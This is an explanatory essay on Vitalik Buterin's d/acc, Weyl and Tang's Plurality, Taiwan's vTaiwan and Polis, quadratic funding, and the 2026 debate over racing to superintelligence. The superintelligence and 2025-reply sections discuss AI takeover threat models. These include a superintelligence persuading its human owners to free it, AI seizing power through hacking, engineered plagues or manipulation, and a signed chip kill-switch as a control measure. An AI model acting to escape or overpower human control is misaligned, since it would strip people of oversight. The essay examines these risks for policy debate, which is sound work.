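# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and his case for Plurality and Taiwan's digital democracy

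## Background: Buterin, Weyl, Tang and Taiwan's digital democracy

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and writer who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep synchronised without a central operator. In November 2023 he proposed d/acc, a programme to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In August 2024 he reviewed *Plurality*, a book by the economist Glen Weyl and by Audrey Tang, who served as Taiwan's first digital minister from 2016 to 2024. Weyl and Tang also use the name for their social philosophy of cooperation across diverse groups. Roughly, Plurality is about how people who disagree can decide things together, whereas d/acc is about which technologies to build. Much of Weyl and Tang's evidence for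 Plurality comes from Taiwan, where programmers and officials have built online tools for public consultation since 2012.

### Why a blockchain needs governance

Cryptocurrency grew out of the cypherpunk movement, whose members wrote software to escape control by governments and corporations. Their earlier tools, such as encrypted messaging and file-sharing networks, mostly had to evade that control. Buterin (2024) points out in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* that blockchains are different because they last for years and their software keeps changing, so their users need a way to decide on changes. Blockchains also depend on mathematical research and open-source code, which are public goods, meaning that many people benefit from them whether or not they paid. A firm that runs on Ethereum gains from a security fix even if a rival financed it, so each has a reason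 to wait for the other to pay. A state can solve this problem by taxing its citizens, but a network that people joined partly to avoid outside control needs another way to fund this work.

Buterin at first hoped to find a provably optimal governance mechanism, but five years later he had worked out theoretical reasons why none could exist. Weyl came to similar problems from economics. In *Radical Markets*, written with Eric Posner, he looked for better versions of property rights and democracy, and one of his proposals was quadratic voting. Voters can express how strongly they feel by buying more votes, but the price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs one credit and ten votes cost a hundred.

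### Quadratic funding

Quadratic voting works on a fixed list of options. Often nobody knows in advance which projects deserve money, and for this case Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, carried the idea over from votes to donations. (Zoë Hitzig was then at Harvard.) Anyone may propose a project, people donate to the ones they value, and a sponsor tops the donations up by a rule now known as quadratic funding:

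total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, with no subsidy at all. Four people giving $25 each would bring in $400. The rule also discourages splitting: if the hundred donors divide into two projects of fifty, each project gets $2,500 and the two together get half of what the one would have had.

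Quadratic funding uses squares and square roots to correct the underfunding of public goods. Under ordinary charity, a self-interested donor stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth only a dollar to her. If a thousand people benefit equally, that dollar is worth a thousand dollars to all of them together, so the project is badly underfunded. Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from donor *i* raises the total by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars, so she keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars to her. These fractions add up to exactly 1 across all donors, so the last dollar spent brings the whole community one dollar of benefit, which is the economist's condition for the right amount of a public good.

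The proof assumes that organisers can tell real people apart and that donors act independently; two colluding donors are enough to break it. It also assumes that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires. For a sponsor with a limited budget, Buterin and his co-authors propose adding a share α of the quadratic total to a share 1 − α of the plain sum of donations. With α at one tenth, the hundred one-dollar donors would raise $1,090. But projects are then underfunded again, by a factor of about 1/α. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, examined rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software this way, and found that the matching money ran out early, and faster because donors spread small gifts over many projects.

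### From *Radical Markets* to *Plurality*

Weyl's thinking then moved from individuals to groups. In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) defines pluralism as a view of society that acknowledges many different social and cultural groups and tries to help them thrive and cooperate. Institutionally, it holds that groups matter in themselves and that no single group, such as the nation, stands above the rest. Epistemically, it denies that any one rational method can work out the best social order. Weyl grants that this is vaguer than "majority rule" or "capitalism". Of the five principles he draws from it, cooperation across diversity comes closest to a usable rule. It holds that a proposal deserves more credence when its support comes from a range of groups, even if the amount of individual support stays the same. He names Tang among the people he had learned most from since *Radical Markets*.

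The book followed on 20 May 2024. RadicalxChange's *⿻ 數位 Plurality* (2024) describes it as an open-source project written by Weyl, Tang and a multinational community of volunteers. Buterin was one of the volunteers and contributed an example from physics: the motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic, yet people handle trillions of particles well enough every day with abstractions like temperature and pressure. His endorsement also appears on the Plurality website. He therefore reviewed the book as an insider who had co-invented one of its main mechanisms and written a little of its text, which makes his disagreements with it more informative than his praise.

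### Taiwan: fork and merge

In 2012 Kao Chia-liang and other programmers, unhappy with the quality of government websites, founded a community of civic hackers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero"). They took the data from official sites, whose addresses ended in gov.tw, built better versions and put each one at the same address with a zero in place of the "o". Programmers call such copies forks. According to *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, Plurality's chapter on Taiwan, the forks often became more popular than the originals, and some ministers began to merge them back into government services. This let critics of the state improve it without leaving it or having to win an election first.

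A political crisis brought the two sides closer. In March 2014 students and activists of the Sunflower Movement occupied the legislature for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Volunteers from g0v broadcast and documented the occupation, and Tang helped run the protesters' communications. Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet member, afterwards took Tang on as a "reverse mentor". According to the case library Participedia, Tsai asked for volunteers at a g0v hackathon that December to build a platform where the whole nation could deliberate on policy. They built vTaiwan, which opened in 2015. Tang joined the cabinet the following year.

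### How Polis finds agreement

The best-known component of vTaiwan is Polis, an open-source program from Seattle. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They cannot reply to each other, which limits trolling.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the program's makers, describes how the software processes votes. The program builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, scores agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills the gaps with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and a clustering step divides the map into two to five opinion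 groups. The program uses only the votes, not the text of the statements, and nobody specifies what the groups stand for.

To find common ground, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplies these probabilities together. Suppose one group has 1,000 people and another has 100. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller has the support of 83% of everyone, but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher. A ranking rule that favours statements approved by people who usually disagree is called a bridging algorithm, and it applies Weyl's principle of cooperation across diversity.

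### The Uber case

In 2015 vTaiwan asked whether UberX, whose private drivers competed with licensed taxis, had to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. From 30 June a moderator seeded the discussion with statements such as "I am a Taxi driver" and opinions on insurance and tax. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to draw a wider mix of participants. Voting ran from 15 July to mid-August. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes in *Sorting a Public?*.

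The map showed one main division, between supporters and opponents of Uber. But people on both sides wanted liability insurance, put safety first and thought taxis could be better. Almost everyone agreed with seven statements. Some were specific, such as the registration of private passenger vehicles, but the call for "a fair regulatory regime" was vague.

Uber, taxi associations, ministries and experts then held a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Tang says it lasted two hours, took its agenda from the online round, and kept to one narrow question about unlicensed drivers charging for rides, leaving out the "sharing economy" and other large themes. Officials had to answer each point the groups had agreed on. On 23 May 2016, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Taxis would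 no longer all have to be yellow, and app-based operators could run "high-end" services if they did not undercut existing fares. The dispute with Uber continued, and fines for its drivers rose.

Moats and Tseng re-examined the daily voting data and were less impressed. The program found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third. Shortly after the groups fell to two, the statements turned into plain praise or blame of Uber. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two camps helped to harden them. They also found that a busy moderator had reworded many statements and deleted several that accused the government of failing to enforce existing law. Their point about moderation is solid, and the makers of Polis admit that the method relies on benevolent moderators. Their evidence on polarisation is weaker, because they say they cannot separate cause from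 effect and their maps leave out negative votes, which would show a split most clearly.

### Taiwan's record

vTaiwan's record beyond its showcase Uber case is more mixed. In August 2018 its website listed 26 cases and said that 80% had led to "decisive government action". MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports the same percentage. Weyl and Tang's book gives 28 issues, 80% of them leading to "legislative action", and about 200,000 users at the peak, or 1% of the population. Both success rates come from people close to the project, and "decisive government action" does not mean quite the same thing as "legislative action". If both sources counted cases the same way, vTaiwan had handled nearly all of them by August 2018.

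Whether a vTaiwan consultation led to government action depends on what counts as action. The finance ministry had been stuck on the question of online alcohol sales for about four years when about 450 citizens took it up on vTaiwan in March 2016. Within weeks they agreed that buyers should pay by card and collect their orders at convenience stores, to keep children from buying alcohol. The government put this into a draft bill in April, but a new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol bill never became law. A vTaiwan consultation on financial technology did lead to a law, which lets firms test new services on a small scale.

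vTaiwan's outcomes did not bind the government. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Kao complained that officials used it only for digital questions when they could have tried it on pensions or labour law, and warned of "openwashing", a mere show of transparency. In 2018 a legislator of the ruling party said that it had at times come "close to death". Plurality partly attributes vTaiwan's later decline to the pandemic, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since vTaiwan was already in trouble by 2018. The book also gives reasons that predate the pandemic: the process took a lot of volunteer labour, and no rule obliged officials to respond.

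On Join, the government's own platform, a petition with 5,000 supporters obliges the responsible agency to give a reasoned answer, though not to comply. Nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on Join by 2018, and Weyl and Tang estimate that about half the population has used it over its lifetime. More than 10,000 people voted in one debate on caning drunk drivers and sex offenders, and the points of agreement were about prevention, such as alcohol locks in cars. The debate did not settle the issue, and in August 2026 the legislature approved an opposition proposal for a referendum on judicial caning, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported.

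By 2025, vTaiwan had become a small civic laboratory. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes five to seven active volunteers, about 50 participants at each event and no direct government support. The volunteers still have some influence. For example, the National Human Rights Commission included some of their feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law. But they have no figures on how many policies they have shaped.

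Weyl and Tang make broader claims for Taiwan than vTaiwan alone could support, citing low Covid-19 mortality without lockdowns, steady growth and elections that withstood disinformation. Some of this does trace back to g0v, whose volunteers used open government data in early 2020 to map which shops still had masks. But Weyl and Tang concede that they have not traced cause and effect across so many projects, and they also credit closed borders, island geography and a vice-president who was an epidemiologist for the pandemic outcome. The evidence from Taiwan supports a narrower claim, that the method can break deadlocks on specific questions when a minister wants an answer.

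The bridging idea has spread more widely than vTaiwan. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), lets users propose explanatory notes on posts and shows those rated highly by people who disagree about most other notes. It places everyone on a single spectrum of opinion, whereas Polis looks for several groups. Buterin attributes much of its success to the "unfair advantage" of starting on a platform that already had hundreds of millions of users. Another advantage over vTaiwan is that a note that gets the required ratings appears under the post without a ministry having to agree.

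## d/acc: the argument for favouring defensive technology

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress driven by markets. Buterin responded a month later with *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay that introduced d/acc. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought the order in which technologies were developed mattered. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2024 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, noted that both Andreessen and a popular account warning of AI catastrophe had shared the essay approvingly.

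### The premises

Buterin begins with the harm done by delaying technology. A chart of life expectancy since 1900 shows dips during the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. If this century brings gains on a similar scale, delaying technology by even ten years would lead to a great many deaths.

The direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. Some technologies repair the harm that others do, and the pursuit of profit does not reliably produce them. Buterin points to smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, where people set out to fix the damage and largely succeeded. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, accepts this but observes that Buterin never says how markets would have to change. Safety is often a public good, which markets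 underfund. Nielsen adds that progress sometimes means giving up a technology, as with asbestos and CFCs. The ozone layer supports both men's points, because governments restricted the CFCs that were destroying it, and the restrictions created a market for substitutes.

Buterin's next premise is that AI differs from earlier inventions. The printing press alarmed people and turned out well, but he thinks AI may be a much rarer kind of event, in which a more capable species displaces a less capable one. In 2023 he put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 10%. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered his estimate to 8 or 9%, mainly because progress seemed to have slowed. That reason has since weakened, and by November 2026 Buterin was stressing how far AI had come since the chatbots of 2024.

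Buterin is almost as worried about the people who promise to keep AI safe. Too many of their plans, he writes, involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Past rulers could not watch everyone, and they relied on soldiers who might refuse orders. AI could remove both limits by interpreting everything that surveillance collects and by running robot armies that would not refuse. Buterin also polled his followers on three platforms, asking whether they would rather see a dangerous technology delayed by ten years or monopolised. He asked about three possible monopolists, and large majorities chose delay in all nine polls. His followers don't represent the general public, but their preference for delay is telling because they are so enthusiastic about technology.

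The last premise concerns the offence-defence balance, or how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. Where defence is easy, fewer people die and fewer resources go into conflict. Buterin also makes the less obvious claim that free government does better there, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. Switzerland's mountains made invasion difficult but still allowed trade, and the Swiss kept an unusually local form of government. In Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, communities lived for centuries largely beyond the reach of lowland states. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, cavalry could travel far and conquerors built vast empires.

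Buterin chose these examples, and others fit his argument less well. Medieval castles also made defence easy, but they protected whoever could afford to build them, which helped keep feudal lords in power. Buterin concedes the point when he says he wants defence like Switzerland's and not like a castle's. Easy defence therefore helps free government only if ordinary people have access to it, so decentralisation matters as much to d/acc as defence does.

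### What separates d/acc from its neighbours

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains his position by considering what would happen without each of its parts. Without the preference for defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised version of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. Spreading powerful technology widely may prevent one group from ruling everyone, but if the technology favours attackers, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently.

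Without acceleration, d/acc becomes an attempt to slow technology down. Buterin accepts that this can work for a time, and cites the limited spread of nuclear weapons as an example. He thinks it cannot work forever, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead.

Without decentralisation, d/acc comes close to differential technology development, the idea of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed that idea, also described a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads sound and video for machines to monitor. The tag might well reduce risk, so it is compatible with differential technology development, but d/acc excludes it because Buterin thinks a central authority can itself be a source of danger. He cites Covid-19 as evidence. Governments had funded research that makes viruses more dangerous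 in order to study them, which may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

### Four fields of defence

Large-scale physical defence includes keeping people alive when supply chains fail. Buterin expects that in a nuclear war, these failures would kill more people than the blasts themselves. A village with its own solar panels and batteries would be harder to cut off from electricity.

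To illustrate biological defence, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers are updated to detect the new virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the disease dies out. For example, if each patient would normally infect three others and clean air halves that to 1.5, masks and staying at home need to prevent only 40% of the remaining infections to bring the number down to 0.9. An outbreak shrinks whenever this number is below one, so it could end without closing cities or compelling anyone.

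Cyber defence covers cryptography, blockchains and secure software. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A shopper could use one to show she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth. Some government identity systems have begun to use these proofs.

Buterin distinguishes cyber defence, where nearly everyone agrees who the attacker is, from "info-defence", which protects against scams, falsehoods and similar harms where people may disagree. His main example of info-defence is Community Notes, which needs no appointed judge of truth. He also values prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates. In the 2042 story, people take the outbreak seriously because a prediction market puts the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%.

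Buterin brings Plurality into the 2023 essay through this field. He praises Polis but concedes that it is not strictly defensive, since it helps well-meaning people agree and does not protect them from anyone. He also tells followers of Weyl's pluralism that d/acc is compatible with their philosophy. In the follow-up, he calls Polis "progressive" social technology and adds a second axis to his chart of d/acc, running from "survive" to "thrive". He mentions Taiwan there only once, for making advertisers liable for false claims, and leaves out its digital democracy.

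Buterin shows that the same research often serves both ends of the new axis. Cheap medical imaging, for example, helps with both disease and brain-computer interfaces. But almost any useful invention helps somebody to thrive, and the more of these inventions d/acc includes, the less useful it is to a funder deciding what to turn down.

### Superintelligence

Buterin doubts that humans could stay in charge of machines far more intelligent than themselves. He compares the situation to an eight-year-old legally owning an adult as a slave. Given enough time to talk, most adults could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. Competition would also weaken human control, because societies that let AI make the decisions would outperform those that kept humans in charge. Nielsen finds this plausible but too quick, since people still run the world chess championship even though chess is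 very competitive and computers play it much better than any human. But a general AI might have uses for money or territory, while a chess program has no use for the championship.

Some advocates of decentralisation hope that many AIs will keep one another in check. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this depends on how the AIs improve. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, the leader pulls away. For illustration, if two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1 and each grows at a rate proportional to its capability, the leader remains 10% ahead. If each instead grows at a rate proportional to the square of its capability, the leader reaches 110 by the time the follower reaches 10. A single breakthrough could open the gap even faster. Buterin does not claim to know which pattern will hold, but he is unwilling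 to rely on the AIs staying close in capability.

Buterin hopes that humans will merge with AI. People would first build AI as a tool and avoid highly autonomous agents. Brain-computer interfaces would then shorten the loop between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually the superintelligence would be a combination of the two. Wiblin suspects this hope is vain, and Buterin's own example of the eight-year-old child gives him some support. A faster connection does not make the brain faster. If the machine does nearly all the thinking, the human part may have no more control than the child.

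### Objections and the 2025 reply

Smog and acid rain built up over years, and people could see the damage and respond. Critics of the 2023 essay objected that there might be no such chance with superintelligence, since a civilisation that loses control of it may get only one try. Buterin's environmental examples do not rebut this objection, because humanity survived each of those problems long enough to fix it.

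Another difficulty is that a large organisation can build more of almost anything, including defences. AI may increase this advantage, since thousands of copies of one system can work together more easily than thousands of separate firms. Cryptography is the best counterexample, because an ordinary laptop can encrypt a message that no government can read, but few other defences have this property. In info-defence, the attacker may even have the advantage, because it is easier to train an AI to persuade people, where success is simple to measure, than to help them judge well.

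The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which left too little time to build good defences, so the world would need to slow down dangerous AI as well. Buterin had suggested no specific way to do this in 2023, but he proposed two in January 2025.

The milder one is legal liability, starting with the people who use AI. Users decide what the system does, so if they might have to pay for damage, they would want AI that follows their intentions closely, which Buterin compares to "mecha suits for the human mind". Some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for the companies that offer or develop AI. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment an AI hacks while causing a disaster, which would give every laboratory and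 data centre a reason to improve its security. He prefers liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. For example, a proposed California law, SB-1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that needs fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. If any body refused to sign, all the chips would stop. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's, and governments would find it hard to exempt their own armies.

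This is a large concession for someone who distrusts central authority. The design limits the three bodies' power, since they could stop the machines but not direct them, and consumer devices would be exempt. But they could still halt much of the world economy. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years. The measures would allow time to develop d/acc technologies, which he matches to the ways an AI might seize power: cyber defence against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague and info-defence against manipulation.

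### The dispute with Scott Alexander

By late 2026, people who expected superintelligence soon were arguing about whether to keep building it. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the view that employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign immediately and publicly explain why. The essayist Scott Alexander argued against it. Buterin, who has considered Alexander a hero since his teens, replied on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), in which he claims only "medium confidence".

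His target is what Alexander calls Plan C, in which companies that take safety seriously would race to widen their lead. Just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander sees this as a fallback and would much prefer a pause that included everyone.

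Buterin criticises Plan C using an idea from one of Alexander's old essays, which praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence serves both sides equally well. Plan C fails this test because any company convinced of its own virtue could follow it. If several did, each would see the others as a threat, and the plan would cause the race it was meant to win. d/acc applies the same test to technology by favouring tools that are more useful for protecting than for destroying. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin also doubts that the leader would know how to make a superintelligence safe and could keep control of it under great pressure. He also objects that people outside the leader's home country would have no enforceable claim to the benefits.

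As an alternative, Buterin wants to spread defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also proposes a "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, among several countries so that no one organisation held them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks, oversight across borders and public access to models. Public access conflicts with dividing the weights, since anyone can copy a published model. The two proposals make more sense as responses to different levels of danger. The last part of Buterin's essay covers what he would do if he were more afraid of superintelligence and open models, and divided weights suit that case better.

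Alexander answered that the better side need not surrender when the two sides fail to reach an agreement. Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*: he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the main point, that the weapon may kill everyone no matter who builds it. He prefers the example of a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and then to restore democracy, because a government that had stopped the cartels would still have to arrest the militia.

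The two men disagree mostly about how much a careful builder reduces the danger. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the case that the reduction is large. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and only a company with a lead can afford them, so if the leaders stopped now, rivals with riskier habits would catch up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause meant to avoid this problem. One company stops capability research, moves its staff to safety and products, and starts again if nobody follows. It would lose some of its lead but would not be surrendering, so Alexander's comparisons do not apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical gap is smaller than it looks, because Alexander still supports a global pause. Buterin's argument shows why Plan C is a bad rule for every company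 to follow, but not that defensive tools will be ready in time, which was also the weak point of d/acc in 2025.

### Cyber defence in 2026

Computer security offers the earliest evidence on that question and is a hard test of Buterin's categories. A program that searches code for flaws is defensive when the code's owner runs it and offensive when a thief does. The outcome depends on who runs it first and how long repairs take. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), an opinion article, looks back at an investment fund on Ethereum that lost a large sum in 2016 when an attacker exploited a flaw in its code. The article predicts that AI will find such flaws faster than humans can fix them. This is a serious worry for existing software, because defenders have to find every flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one.

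Buterin's answer is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. If the proof rules out a type of flaw, even a cleverer attacker cannot find one of that type. Few projects used formal verification because experts took so long to write the proofs, but AI is changing this. In February 2026 Buterin estimated that a new, simpler layer for Ethereum could take up to five years, or less with AI-assisted coding and verification, as the news site Yellow reported in *'Cypherpunk Principled, Non-Ugly Ethereum'*. Later that year, in his reply to Alexander, he cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of what AI could now do.

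AI that can prove a theorem like the Riemann hypothesis should also make software easier to verify. But the Riemann hypothesis is already stated precisely, whereas a program's owner has to specify what "secure" means, and a proof cannot protect against dangers the specification leaves out. It also doesn't help with the large amount of old software that nobody has verified, or with an employee who gives away a password. Whether a bug-finding AI counts as defensive therefore depends on the means of repair, since it favours defenders if they can rewrite and verify their code quickly and attackers otherwise.

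A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the secret keys behind the digital signatures that most blockchains use, allowing its owner to spend other people's money. Post-quantum cryptography relies on mathematical problems that such a computer is not known to solve efficiently. EconoTimes reported that by early December 2026 the exchange Binance was moving currency it keeps offline as part of a post-quantum upgrade. A company can make that decision alone, but upgrading a blockchain requires its users to agree on new rules and then move their funds before such a computer is built.

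## Buterin's review of Plurality: what he accepts and what he disputes

Buterin came to *Plurality* asking what people who see themselves as principled defenders of freedom should defend today. In 2024 Florida banned lab-grown meat, and many self-described libertarians approved. The best argument he could find for their position was that once such a product is legal, society reorganises around it, and life gets harder for anyone who wants to avoid it. Something similar has happened with digital payments in Sweden, where even the central bank worries about people's access to cash. Letting everyone choose does not settle such cases, because one person's choices change other people's options.

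### An alternative to technocracy and libertarianism

Weyl and Tang compare Plurality with two other visions of the future. Under technocracy, AI and a small elite produce plenty for everyone, but nobody else has much say. Under libertarianism, property and contracts are secure, founders build what they like, and people protect themselves mainly by leaving. Plurality would use the internet to learn far more about what people want than an election can. According to Buterin, Weyl fears that technocracy would lead to authoritarian rule, libertarianism to conflict, and present-day democracy to stagnation. The comparison favors Plurality because it weighs the dangers of the alternatives against hopes for a system that exists only in part, in places like Taiwan and Estonia.

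Libertarians also want room for many ways of life, so Buterin asks what Plurality adds. He answers that Plurality tries to get different groups to cooperate, while libertarians mostly leave them alone, and that it emphasizes that people belong to several groups at once. Weyl and Tang take this second idea from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that city dwellers become individuals because each of them belongs to a different combination of groups. Buterin contrasts them with Balaji Srinivasan, who wants online communities to grow into new "network states". Srinivasan might give people who eat lab-grown meat a city of their own. But someone who likes the meat may also want to stay near her family and her church, and Weyl and Tang would look for rules that let her eat it without moving away.

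### Scam detection as a test case

Two weeks after Florida's ban, Google announced that Android phones would analyse calls as they happened and warn users who seemed to be talking to a scammer. The analysis runs on the phone, and no personal data leaves it. Buterin, who knows people who have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to scams, thought this was exactly the kind of technology that fits d/acc. But Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, objected. Buterin understands her to mean that the feature is a step towards something more oppressive, since software that scans calls for fraud could later scan them for other things.

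Weyl prefers Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that examines incoming messages on the phone. Users can separately switch on or off the filters that check web links, check cryptocurrency addresses and look for rumours. If the operator added a filter that treated information about transgender care as dangerous, a user could leave it off and keep the protection against fraud. With an all-or-nothing scanner, she would have to accept that filter to keep the fraud protection.

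All of Message Checker's filters come from one company, so Buterin would like operating systems to let users choose among competing filters from businesses and charities. This answers Whittaker only as long as users can choose. A government could make one filter compulsory, and many people never change the default settings. Buterin concedes that companies do not offer this freedom automatically and that other institutions would have to encourage them, but he does not say which institutions. He also does not discuss the risk that a persuasive scammer can talk a victim into switching off an optional filter.

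Taiwan supplemented filters with public consultation. In 2024 scammers were running advertisements with AI-generated likenesses of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Tang says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do, then chose a representative sample of 447 volunteers by lottery. They met online in 44 groups, and 85% agreed on a package of measures. Unsigned advertisements would count as probable scams, platforms would be liable for victims' losses, and the government could slow down services that refused to comply. The resulting law passed with support from several parties, and Tang says impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94% by 2025.

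That figure compares before and after, so it does not isolate the law's effect. Tang also overstated the result in March 2025, telling the podcaster Nate Hagens that fraudulent advertisements had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan. But the case complicates the lesson Buterin draws from Message Checker, because nobody in Taiwan can opt out of a slower connection to a platform that breaks the law. Tang justifies the rule on the grounds that a cross-section of citizens agreed to it, and concludes that the strongest anti-fraud technology in a democracy is legitimacy rather than a filter.

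### The correlation discount

Quadratic voting accounts for how strongly each person feels. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang also try to correct for the disproportionate power of people who vote alike. Suppose 10,000 people vote by tossing a coin. Most of their votes cancel out, leaving a typical gap of only about √10,000 = 100 votes between the two sides. A person who controlled 100 votes could therefore shift the result about as much as all 10,000 voters together. Weyl and Tang propose a correlation discount. Independent votes would add up as usual, but N votes that always move together would count as √N, so a bloc of 10,000 would have a weight of 100.

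Buterin compares the idea with American federalism. The Senate gives every state two members, while the electoral college allocates votes roughly by population. If voters in the same state were perfectly correlated, the square-root rule would give a state of ten million about 3.2 times the weight of a state of one million, a result between those of the two systems.

The coin-toss calculation understates the power of independent people who lean the same way. If each of the 10,000 has a 55% chance of voting yes, the yes side wins by about 1,000 votes on average. People may also agree for good reasons. The residents of a polluted district might all vote to clean it up without anyone organising them, and the discount would still reduce the weight of their votes. Buterin presents the discount as a correction for masses of people who think alike because they follow the same media, but a formula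 based only on votes would treat the residents the same way.

Somebody also has to work out who is correlated with whom. If a program did this by reading social media posts, people would write posts to look independent, or have bots do it for them. Buterin instead proposes asking people to vote on several issues at once and measuring correlation from those votes.

### Collusion and the pairwise mechanism

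He first developed this approach for quadratic funding, which two colluders can exploit without limit. If each gives $1,000 to a project they secretly own, the formula awards the project $4,000, so they profit by $2,000, and if each gives $1 million, they profit by $2 million.

The subsidy in quadratic funding is a sum over pairs of donors, and two colluders can increase their pair's share by donating more. Buterin's pairwise mechanism instead gives each pair a fixed budget, split across everything the two agree on. If the budget is $10, the colluders can extract at most $10, however much they donate.

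The same method works for voting. Each pair of voters has one vote between them, and it is divided equally among the issues on which they agree. Buterin gives an example with five voters, in which YES wins issue C by 3 to 2 on an ordinary count. These votes reproduce his totals:

| Voter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charlie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
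| David | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eve | No | No | No | No |

Alice and Bob agree on all four issues, so their pair contributes 1/4 of a vote to YES on C. Charlie agrees with each of them on three issues, so those two pairs contribute 1/3 each. YES gets 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12. David and Eve agree only on C, so their pair contributes a full vote to NO, which wins by 1 to 11/12.

Buterin argues that someone who controls many accounts would have them all vote the same way, which would give them the lowest weight. That is true if the owner cares about every issue. But suppose Alice and Bob are colluding and care only about issue C. Bob can vote against Alice on A, B and D, so that their votes there cancel out, and the pair's contribution to C rises from 1/4 to 1. YES then wins C comfortably. They do lose influence on the other issues, but that loss is small if C is worth a lot of money.

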